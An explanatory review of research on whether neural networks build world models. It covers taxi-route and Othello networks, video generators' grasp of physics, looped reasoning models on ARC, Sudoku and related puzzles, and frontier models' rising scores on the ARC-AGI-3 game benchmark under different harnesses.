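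When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a hard version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the hard detour rides still failed, so losing track of its position may not be the network's only problem.

By the same measure, the researchers could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from inside a network trained on shortest routes, and it failed every ride in the hard detour test. The original conclusion that the map is incoherent still seems right for networks trained this way.

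### Learning new questions about the same world

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) changed the task itself, whereas a detour changes only the route. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

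Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to output this force, using 1% of the true values for our own solar system. Its predictions of the remaining forces were poor. They then trained it further on 10,000 systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and none resembled Newton's.

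The test is harder than it looks because a planet's orbit depends very little on its mass. When we divide the force by the planet's mass to get its acceleration, the mass cancels out, so a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. The network therefore had to output something it could hardly infer from its input, whereas the comparison system that recovered Newton's law was given the masses. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out the distance r, which is visible in every orbit.

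The same study ran a similar test with Othello. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different games that reached the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one that had never seen the game scored 0.71. The Othello-trained network was also worse at telling different boards apart. The networks tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, its drawing was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

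This need not contradict the editable board in Othello-GPT, because the experiments test different things. The edits show that a network uses its board to choose legal moves. The random labels test whether further training builds on that board when the network learns something new, and it may not. A network can also group states by their legal moves and still have a real map. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where it helps because a network that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still make a legal turn.

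### Whether video generators learn physics

Video is closer to the situations a driver faces, and some developers present video generators as simulators of the physical world. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators with 22 million to 456 million weights on simple simulated scenes, such as a ball rolling at a constant speed. Each generator was given three frames, enough to work out the speed, and had to continue the video.

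Within the range of object sizes and speeds in its training videos, a video generator with 310 million weights made an average speed error of 0.012, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Using larger networks and a hundred times more training videos did not reliably reduce it.

The generators seemed to copy the nearest example they had learned. Those trained only on fast balls sped up a slow one. When the training also included mirror images, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. Generators trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square in every test. They did much better at combining familiar objects in new ways. In scenes with several falling and colliding objects, people judged 67% of videos of new combinations to be physically wrong when the generator had trained on 6 combinations,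 but only 10% when it had trained on 60. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) presents a design that extrapolates learned motion beyond its training range, but leaves realistic scenes to future work.

Other tests measure whether a network's prediction error rises when a video shows an impossible event. The network predicts part of the video from the rest, and its error serves as a measure of surprise. Using this method, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found that models that predict in representation space, such as V-JEPA, detected several kinds of impossible event, including objects that vanish. Models that predict pixels performed closer to chance.

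Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, then built a harder test. It has 1,416 realistic videos in which something hides part of the action, arranged in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so its appearance alone gives nothing away. Guessing would get 50%:

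| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 (about 600 million weights) | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (4 billion weights) | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| People | not given | 92.4% |

The drop suggests that the models' success on the first test depended on its simple scenes. Surprise is also a crude measure. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that researchers usually average it over large parts of the picture or long stretches of time, so they can't tell whether the model reacted to the impossible event or to something else. Probes do little better on this material. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a linear probe on a version of V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible events only about 58% of the time.

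On the older tests, generators contain more information about physics than their videos suggest. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran three generators backwards from real videos to recover the generators' internal states. A probe on the best one, which has 1.3 billion weights, told plausible from implausible clips 81% of the time, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. A probe on the compressed video that the generator takes as input scored only 50%, so the network itself must have computed the difference. Such generators still produce videos that break the same laws.

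### A few millimetres from the edge of a table

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) tests current video models on 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite futures. In one pair, a box sits far enough onto a table to stay there in the first picture, but slightly further out in the second, so that it will fall. A model passes a pair only if it shows the right outcome for both pictures. Random guessing would pass 25% of pairs, and a model that always shows the same outcome would pass none.

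The best of 11 video models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3% of the pairs. Its successes were mostly on realistic scenes, and no model passed more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. The models usually showed the same outcome for both pictures, and they changed it about as often after a shift that didn't matter as after one that did. Two AI models judged what each video showed. Counting unclear videos as failures lowers the scores somewhat, but it can't explain why models made the box fall in both videos.

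When the prompt stated the correct outcome, Gemini Omni Flash passed 73.7% of pairs, so it could often show the right outcome but had not predicted it unaided. Gemini 4 Argon, which answers in words, passed 87.3% of the realistic pairs from the same pictures, compared with 31.3% for the best video model. When it could write code to measure the picture, it passed 93.3%, and on simulated scenes close to the tipping point it was right more than 99% of the time. Adding a physics simulator made almost no difference. The hard part was measuring the state accurately, and after that even a simple rule was enough to predict the outcome.

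*Dreaming in Distribution* (Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2026) found a related tendency in video generators. The test used 1,487 real videos of accidents and mistakes, each cut off when the outcome became unavoidable. Without further guidance, the generators tended to return the action to something routine, so a child about to stumble might keep running. When another AI system described the coming accident from the earlier frames, the generated videos came closer to what really happened. Routine continuations are much more common than accidents, so a model trained to produce likely videos will favour them.

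### What makes a network track the state

These results are consistent if a network can hold a good record of the state and still choose some of its outputs by a shortcut. Whether it uses the record or a shortcut depends heavily on the training data. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random games. The usual legal-move tests and probes hardly distinguished them. But after forced detours, the network trained on random games played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Champions choose good moves, so their games cover few of the possible boards, and a network can predict them fairly well from familiar openings. In random games, only the rules help a network predict the next move.

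Training goals and size also matter, though less. When Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller taxi network to predict its own next latent state as well as the next turn, they could read the connections between intersections from it more accurately than from a small network trained only to predict turns (94.8% against 81.9%). The two performed almost equally well on the detour test (78.5% against 77.5%). Both did better on that test than the network with 1.5 billion weights, because they lost track of their position less often.

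Large language models can also solve a problem without treating equivalent situations alike. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its judgements about which further clues were allowed scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Those models are now old, but in the car-wash tests some newer ones also failed to use facts they knew.

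Freeborn calls this pattern "fractured understanding", meaning many skills that are reliable locally but not connected by a small set of principles. Beckmann and colleagues likewise suggest asking which parts of its environment a network tracks and when it uses them, instead of whether it "has a world model". Their evidence comes from a world with a finite number of places and fixed rules. A street has neither, but the lesson about data probably carries over, because recordings of careful drivers, like the shortest taxi routes, contain few mistakes to recover from.

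## What repeated computation adds in controlled comparisons

Much of what the taxi networks learned depended on their training data, which also accounts for part of the best-known result in favour of networks that repeat their computation. In 2025 the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with 7 million weights, scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1 than DeepSeek R1, a much larger language model. TRM got its score under conditions that the language model did not have, so this comparison alone does not show that repeated computation can replace size.

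### What the 7 million weights leave out

TRM trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it will have to solve, along with up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, made by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping colours. When it answers, it receives only the test grid and an identity code, not the examples. The code selects a list of 512 numbers that training has adjusted for that version of the puzzle, and this list is the only link between the examples and the test grid.

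Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much TRM's performance depends on the code. A published copy of TRM solved 40% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles with the correct codes and none with blank or random codes, although the grids and the network were the same.

The lists also take up far more room than the network. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) counted 6.8 million weights in TRM's network and 448.7 million in the table of lists, so the usual figure for TRM's size covers less than 2% of what training adjusts. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) describes the table as an often overlooked memory for individual tasks. Each puzzle uses only its own lists, about 900 on average, so the network that does the computing is small. But the model has to be trained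 again before it can attempt a new puzzle.

Voting also contributes to TRM's 40% score, which comes from running the network on 1,000 altered copies of each test grid and taking the most common answer. When Roye-Azar and colleagues ran TRM once on the original grid, it solved 29.25%, which is still a good result for a network of this size.

### Where the score comes from

ARC Prize had found similar conditions in August 2025, when it examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), TRM's predecessor, in which a slow network guides a fast one. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% of ARC-AGI-2. HRM's developers had reported 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set. ARC Prize considered 32% impressive for a model with 27 million weights.

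It then changed one part at a time. When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two networks, the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's, even though the transformer was untuned and used less computation. So the hierarchy of two networks contributed little. The transformer still sat inside HRM's outer loop, which feeds each answer back in for improvement, and this loop mattered a great deal. Allowing two rounds instead of one during training raised the score by 13 percentage points, and allowing eight doubled it.

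Most of that benefit came from looping during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points more on its first answer than a model trained with only one, and further rounds at test time added much less. Roye-Azar and colleagues found the same in TRM, which solved 38.25% of the puzzles after one recursion step, 40.38% after two and 40.50% after four. Two more steps changed nothing. They used the full 1,000-copy vote at every depth, which may have hidden some improvement in individual answers. Still, the loops seem to have trained the network to produce a good first answer rather than to solve hard puzzles by running more rounds.

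ARC Prize also trained HRM on the evaluation puzzles' examples without the 560 other puzzles in its training set. The score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the model's performance on a puzzle came from training on that puzzle's own examples or those of the other evaluation puzzles.

### Comparisons with networks that do not loop

None of this shows how a network without a loop would have performed. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, September 2026) compared several looped models with a "dense" control, an ordinary eight-layer transformer that answers in a single pass. The paper's own model has 13.6 million weights in four layers, which it applies repeatedly.

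The experiments used two new tasks alongside Sudoku, mazes and ARC. One is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The network is given a starting grid and a number k, and must predict the grid after k steps. In the other task, the network must find the missing operators that turn a list of digits into a given result. For example, given 5, 3, 2 and the result 16, the answer is "plus, times", because (5 + 3) × 2 = 16. The longest problems have 4⁷ = 16,384 possible answers. Training used results up to 101, and the out-of-distribution test used results from 102 to 201.

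The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved completely, with two attempts allowed on ARC:

| | Single pass | HRM | TRM | URM | New looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.30 | 50.00 | 87.40 | 77.60 | 98.41 |
| Mazes | 8.00 | 71.10 | 80.00 | 80.20 | 84.70 |
| Game of Life | 8.17 | 5.00 | 7.11 | 55.42 | 66.08 |
| Missing operators, familiar results | 78.50 | 92.00 | 98.80 | 95.60 | 96.34 |
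| Missing operators, larger results | 7.49 | 13.80 | 36.20 | 28.50 | 71.16 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.50 | 40.30 | 44.60 | 53.25 | 59.50 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.67 | 4.17 | 2.50 | 7.50 | 11.67 |

Looping greatly improves results on Sudoku and mazes. It helps less on ARC-AGI-1, where a single pass already solves more than half as many puzzles as the best looped model. On ARC-AGI-2 the looped model solves seven times as many puzzles as the single pass, but the counts are small, at 14 of 120 (11.67%) against 2 (1.67%).

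The control used much less computation. Each improvement step of the new model applies 4 × (2 × 4 + 4) = 48 layers, and on most tasks it takes 16 steps, so it applies 768 layers while the control applies eight. Shakhvalieva and colleagues say they did not match the two on computation. A deeper ordinary network might have closed some of the gap.

Gao and colleagues, who built the Universal Reasoning Model (URM), compared two transformers on ARC-AGI-1 with matched computation. One had 32 separate layers, and the other applied four layers eight times. With one attempt per puzzle, the first solved 23.75% and the second solved 40.00% with an eighth of the weights. This is the best evidence that repeating layers helps in itself, at least when training data is scarce, because reusing layers gives a network fewer ways to memorise.

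The controls' scores differ widely between papers, though. Gao and colleagues' eight-layer transformer solved 8.50% of ARC-AGI-1 with one attempt, while the eight-layer control of Shakhvalieva and colleagues solved 30.75%. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that its single-pass network solved no Sudokus, and concludes that such networks cannot solve them whatever their capacity. The 18.30% in the table counts against that conclusion. Evidently the way researchers train a control can matter about as much as whether it loops.

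Shakhvalieva and colleagues write that they retrained the older models, but TRM's 87.4% on Sudoku and 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 are exactly the figures its developer published, and URM's Sudoku score also matches its published one. The published TRM learned from 1,000 Sudokus and altered copies of them, while the new model trained on the full training set, which Glass and colleagues put at 3.8 million puzzles. If the older scores come from the earlier papers, some of the new model's lead over TRM on Sudoku is due to training on more data.

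### Which steps to train through

One experiment in the September study changed nothing about how the model computes. Using the missing-operators task, Shakhvalieva and colleagues varied which part of the computation the correction signal passes back through in training. Each improvement step has four cycles, and each cycle has two updates of the fast state and one of the slow state. These are three of the eight settings:

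| The signal passes back through | Familiar results | Larger results, best checkpoint | Larger results, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last fast update and the slow update in each of the last three cycles | 99.60% | 17.88% | 8.80% |
| Both fast updates and the slow update in each of the last two cycles | 96.34% | 71.16% | 71.16% |
| The last fast update and the slow update in all four cycles | 99.31% | 68.54% | 65.53% |

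The first two settings both train through six calls of the network, and both produce models that do very well on familiar results, but one model mostly fails when the results get larger. The score on familiar results therefore doesn't show which model learned a procedure that carries over. The same was true of the two taxi networks, which predicted equally well until the police closed a street.

The researchers ran each setting once, so the exact ranking may not repeat. They also chose the winning setting by its score on the larger results and then reported that score in their main comparison, which somewhat inflates their model's result. But the gap of more than 50 points between two ways of training the same looped network is larger than most of the gaps between HRM, TRM and URM, so some of the differences that papers attribute to architecture may come from training choices.

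### More nesting, or less

HRM's developers thought separating slow and fast thinking was important. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared separate slow and fast modules with a single shared module, keeping the total number of weights the same. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while the separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life. There was almost no difference on the missing operators.

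In October 2026, Neri and colleagues instead added a third state between the fast and slow ones in HRM and TRM, and similar nesting to URM. The extra nesting gave no consistent advantage. URM got 62.20% of the cells and markers in its answers right without it and 61.89% with it. With twice as much training, the figures were 62.79% without it and 62.80% with it. But the researchers had only one GPU, and almost none of their models, including the unmodified ones, could solve a complete puzzle. The comparison therefore can't settle whether nesting would help models that work, and Neri and colleagues leave that question open.

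The November study by Glass and colleagues is more informative because its models solve most of their puzzles. Besides its lead on Sudoku, their single-state version of TRM solved 81.0% of pencil puzzles of six kinds, against 73.4% for TRM, and did about as well on mazes (94.2% against 94.5%). On ARC-AGI-1 it solved 50.0%, against TRM's published 44.6%.

The single state still needs parts that change slowly. When Glass and colleagues let every part change completely at each call, the model solved over 99% of its training Sudokus but only 55.0% of new ones. Giving all parts the same moderate rate of change raised accuracy on new puzzles to 81.9%, and giving them a range of rates raised it to 91.2%. The two separate modules were therefore unnecessary, but the idea behind them, that an answer should change more slowly than the working, seems useful. Glass and colleagues think slower change helps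 mainly by preventing memorisation.

On mazes, an error in the data mattered more than any of these designs. When TRM's software rotated a maze, it also rotated the marked shortest path. Many mazes have several equally short paths, and the rotated one was often not the one the test set counted as correct. TRM solved 84.6% of the mazes without altered copies and 11.7% with them. After Glass and colleagues recomputed the paths, it solved 94.5%.

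### Applying a rule and finding one

In Sudoku, the rule is the same for every puzzle: each digit appears once in every row, column and box. A network can learn it from thousands of solved grids. To solve a hard puzzle, it must apply the rule many times, because filling in one cell may determine a second, which determines a third. Mazes are similar. In the ARC puzzles, every task has its own rule, and the difficulty is working out that rule.

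In HRM and TRM, most of the finding is over before the test begins. Training adjusts the network and the puzzle's list of numbers until they reproduce the example pairs. When the loops run on the test grid, the examples are no longer available, so the loops have nothing from which to discover a rule that training missed. This would explain why extra steps at test time do so little for TRM on ARC. On Sudoku they do a lot. Glass and colleagues ran their trained model for different numbers of steps:

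| Improvement steps at test time | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudokus solved | 85.1% | 91.2% | 94.8% | 96.7% |

The model had trained with at most 16 steps, so it was still making useful progress well beyond its training.

Two results don't fit this distinction neatly. Looping did help on ARC-AGI-1 when computation was matched, perhaps because many ARC rules take several steps to carry out once the network has learned them, or because looping makes it easier for training to find them. The Game of Life only requires applying one rule k times, yet HRM and TRM did no better on it than a single pass. In the one run that the researchers examined closely, even the best model improved by only about two points over its first few improvement steps and then stayed flat up to step 24. One improvement step already contains 48 layers and the patterns run for at most 50 steps of the game,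 so later loops may have had little left to compute.

Finding rules also seems to depend heavily on data and memory. *Structured Sparse Memory* reports a looped model that solved 84% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 46.7% of ARC-AGI-2 with two attempts. The researchers wrote generators that produce new examples for all 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, redesigned the table of puzzle identities, and trained for longer, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

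### From puzzles to general models

In these puzzles, the grid contains everything relevant and nothing else, and a puzzle's rule stays the same across examples. Neither is true of driving, so success on the puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model would handle it.

The looped puzzle models also have trouble learning several kinds of problem at once. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a single model with 27.3 million weights on missing operators, Sudoku, the Game of Life and mazes together. It solved 28.22% of the operator problems, less than 0.1% of the Game of Life problems, and no Sudokus or mazes, though it got 87.5% of the individual maze symbols right. The researchers did only one training run and stopped it after 300 of 2,000 planned rounds, so this doesn't prove that joint training can't work. But mastering Sudoku by looping doesn't show that a network is on its way to handling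 situations in general.

Tests on general language models are more relevant, and their results are mixed. Le and colleagues describe two models that were trained on the same 250 billion tokens and each applied 24 layers. One had 24 separate layers, while the other had 12 and went through them twice. The looped model scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the ordinary one, but it was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better). This makes sense if storing facts about the world uses weights and working things out uses depth.

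Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured prediction loss over 116 training runs and found that applying a block of layers r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes through one block are worth about 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 blocks, although they use as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million weights predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion. The study measured only text prediction, which would barely show the advantage of looping on word problems.

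*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit from looping at a larger scale. Its model, Loopie, applies each layer twice before moving to the next. Loopie has 20 billion weights, and its average score on eight tests overtook that of an ordinary model with 30 billion after about 600 billion tokens of training. Both models trained for the same time, but the researchers estimate that Loopie did about 42% more computation. It could do so because it stores fewer layers, which leaves memory free for larger batches. This is a real practical gain, but it comes from using the hardware better and is weak evidence about reasoning. The eight tests, which include HellaSwag, mostly measure knowledge and common sense. The advantage of looping over adding separate layers was also greatest at two loops, whereas we would expect it to grow with more loops if the model were using them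 to follow long chains of consequences.

A more useful experiment would train two general models, one looped and one not, on the same text with the same amount of computation. Researchers would then test both on chains of controlled length, such as an evening's train delays in which each delay causes the next. In one version, the prompt would state how a delay at one junction affects the next. In another, it would only describe what happened on a few earlier evenings, and the model would have to work out the rule. If looping mainly helps to apply rules, the looped model's lead should grow with the length of the chain in the first version, with little or no lead on short chains in the second. Le and colleagues recommend varying the number of loops separately from the amount of working space, since extra space could produce the same improvement. Both models should also be free to reason in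 writing, because a lead that appears only when the other model has to answer immediately would not show much. A last version could place the facts about the junctions in a page of ordinary station news, so that the model has to decide which facts belong in the chain before following it.

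## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

The looped puzzle models trained on ready-made examples. In an unfamiliar environment, a learner has to produce its own examples by acting. For example, a machine would have to switch the warning lights on and off to learn what they do. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test this kind of learning. The paper introducing the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities it requires: exploring, modelling how the environment works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it.

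### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

Apart from a few lines about the format of replies, a language model gets only this instruction: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It has to find out what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning.

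The designers tried to make knowledge from text useless by leaving out words, numbers, pictures of recognisable things and conventions such as green for "go". The games assume only the basic notions that objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. ARC Prize published 25 games and keeps 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its yearly competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

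Ten members of the public tried each game, with no instructions and about 20 minutes to play. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game can be solved by some people, though a typical person would not solve them all.

### How the score penalises wasted actions

ARC Prize wanted to measure how much experience a player needs, so the score depends on the number of actions:

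score for a level = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level.

Suppose the baseline for the third level of a five-level game is 20 actions, and an agent takes 40. Its score for the level is (20/40)² = 25%. Without the square, it would be 50%. The levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the third makes up 3/15 = 20% of the game's score. The agent therefore earns 5 percentage points from this level, while a player who matched the baseline would earn 20.

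A player who beats the baseline earns slightly more than full marks for that level, which can make up for a slow level. But an agent that finishes only the first three levels can score at most 6/15 = 40% on the game. ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is (1/5)² = 4%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, and an agent can reason for any length of time, so the score rewards working out what an action will do before trying it.

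The baseline is demanding because it excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Three ways to fail

When ARC Prize launched the test on 25 March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the hidden games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Newer models did not beat the top score that spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

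ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, examines 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models to find out what went wrong. AI coding agents compared each record with a written strategy for the game, and people checked the findings. Three kinds of failure were common.

The most frequent failure was to identify an action's local effect correctly but form a false world model. In a game code-named cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth action that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never worked out how to use the two together to reproduce the pattern, and it scored 0% on the game.

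The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for versions of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and other known games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It inferred the rules from a slight visual resemblance and used its actions on moves that made sense only in Breakout. Leaving familiar symbols out of the games didn't prevent these mistakes.

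**Winning a level without learning the game.** In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus 4.7 instead concluded that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to commit to it. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

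The evidence for GPT-5.5 is less direct because its ordinary runs did not return its reasoning. ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that produced a fuller description of its reasoning.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly from July. The table combines ARC Prize's own figures with some that Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* from the competition results published on 4 December. The last two columns show scores for two kinds of harness (the software around a model), which differ in how much memory they give the model.

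| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

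ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. This is well above the 81.2% Faisal gives for the standard harness, so it must come from the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that the leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that a model might solve a game but would need far more exploration than a person.

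Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Notes in a private algebra

On the standard harness, a model can carry forward only what it writes down. Astra's notes were unusually short and precise. In the game s5i5, which has mechanisms that extend, retract and rotate, it wrote the three-step plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms. Another note recorded which cell to click for each operation. In a different game, Astra noted the turn, its coordinates, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing.

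Notes like these record a state, the operations that change it, and a plan. Astra invented the notation as it played. Each entry connects an action to its effect on a named part of the game, so Astra was building the kind of model that ARC Prize had found missing in the spring.

Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflection. Such an equation might be x′ = 2m − x, where x is an object's column, m is the mirror's column and x′ is the reflection's column. If the mirror is at column 20 and the object is at column 14, the reflection is at column 26. The equation also gives the result of moving the mirror to column 22 before the player tries it: the reflection would be at column 30. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the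 model completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

### Writing the game as a program

An agent that can run code can write the rules as a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. This program is a world model, like the learned neural models that robots use to plan, but people can read it, and a computer can check it exactly against everything the agent has seen.

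An invented game shows how this works. The player moves a token around a board of 10 × 10 squares with four keys, and nobody has explained the fifth. On the first level, the agent presses the fifth key once, while the token happens to be on a yellow square, and a door opens. Two programs fit everything the agent has seen:

- **Program A:** the fifth key opens the door.
- **Program B:** the fifth key opens the door only if the token is on a yellow square.

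An agent that keeps program A because it worked will have the same problem Opus 4.7 had in ka59. A careful agent looks for an action for which the two programs predict different results. On the next level, where the door is closed again, it presses the key while the token is on an ordinary square. The result of this one action rules out one of the programs.

If the door stays shut, program B still fits the evidence, and the agent can use it to search for a plan. The token can be on any of 100 squares, and the door is either open or closed, so the game has at most 200 states. Trying all five keys in every state takes at most 1,000 simulated moves, none of which count towards the agent's score. This search finds the shortest way to win. If that takes 12 moves, the agent needs 13 actions, including the experiment. A person exploring by trial and error might well need 20.

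Astra worked similarly when ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for the combat rules, another for the patrols' movements, and a script to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no such tools, so these results reflect the model and its software together.

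Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema around the same idea in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model first decide which objects, variables and relations in the picture make up the state, then work out how each action changes it and write the rule as a program. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the public games in July, while the best score that ARC Prize had verified on the hidden games rose from 7.78% to 30.16% during that month.

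That comparison favours Schema because the public games are easier and people who build harnesses can study them. ARC Prize released its own harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human games. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues also reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize has not verified their scores.

Results on hidden games suggest that the method itself works, though less well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. All the winning systems run without an internet connection, so they can't use the leading commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another competing agent, which uses a model with public weights and runs on one graphics card. The agent tests ideas about the rules in short batches of actions. It saves confirmed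 rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which it can still read when its earlier context is gone. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

Keeping a list of refuted hypotheses is a simple remedy for GPT-5.5's tendency to return to ideas it had already considered. But Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so we can't tell how much the list contributed.

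### What an agent is allowed to remember

At the launch, ARC Prize refused to use special harnesses for its official scores because it wanted to measure how well a model copes with something new, and a harness can contain a lot of human thinking about the test. Its early experiments supported this position. Researchers at Duke University had used three of the public games to develop a harness that let a model search its own history with code. In a variant of another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In yet another game, it scored 0.0% either way.

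OpenAI objected on 29 July that the official harness was not neutral. It had found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

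These are GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games in three harnesses:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema, in which the model writes and tests a program | 95.35% |

If we take the figures at face value, better memory added 25 percentage points, and a procedure for writing and testing explicit models added another 57. Schema's second attempts also contributed to the last figure.

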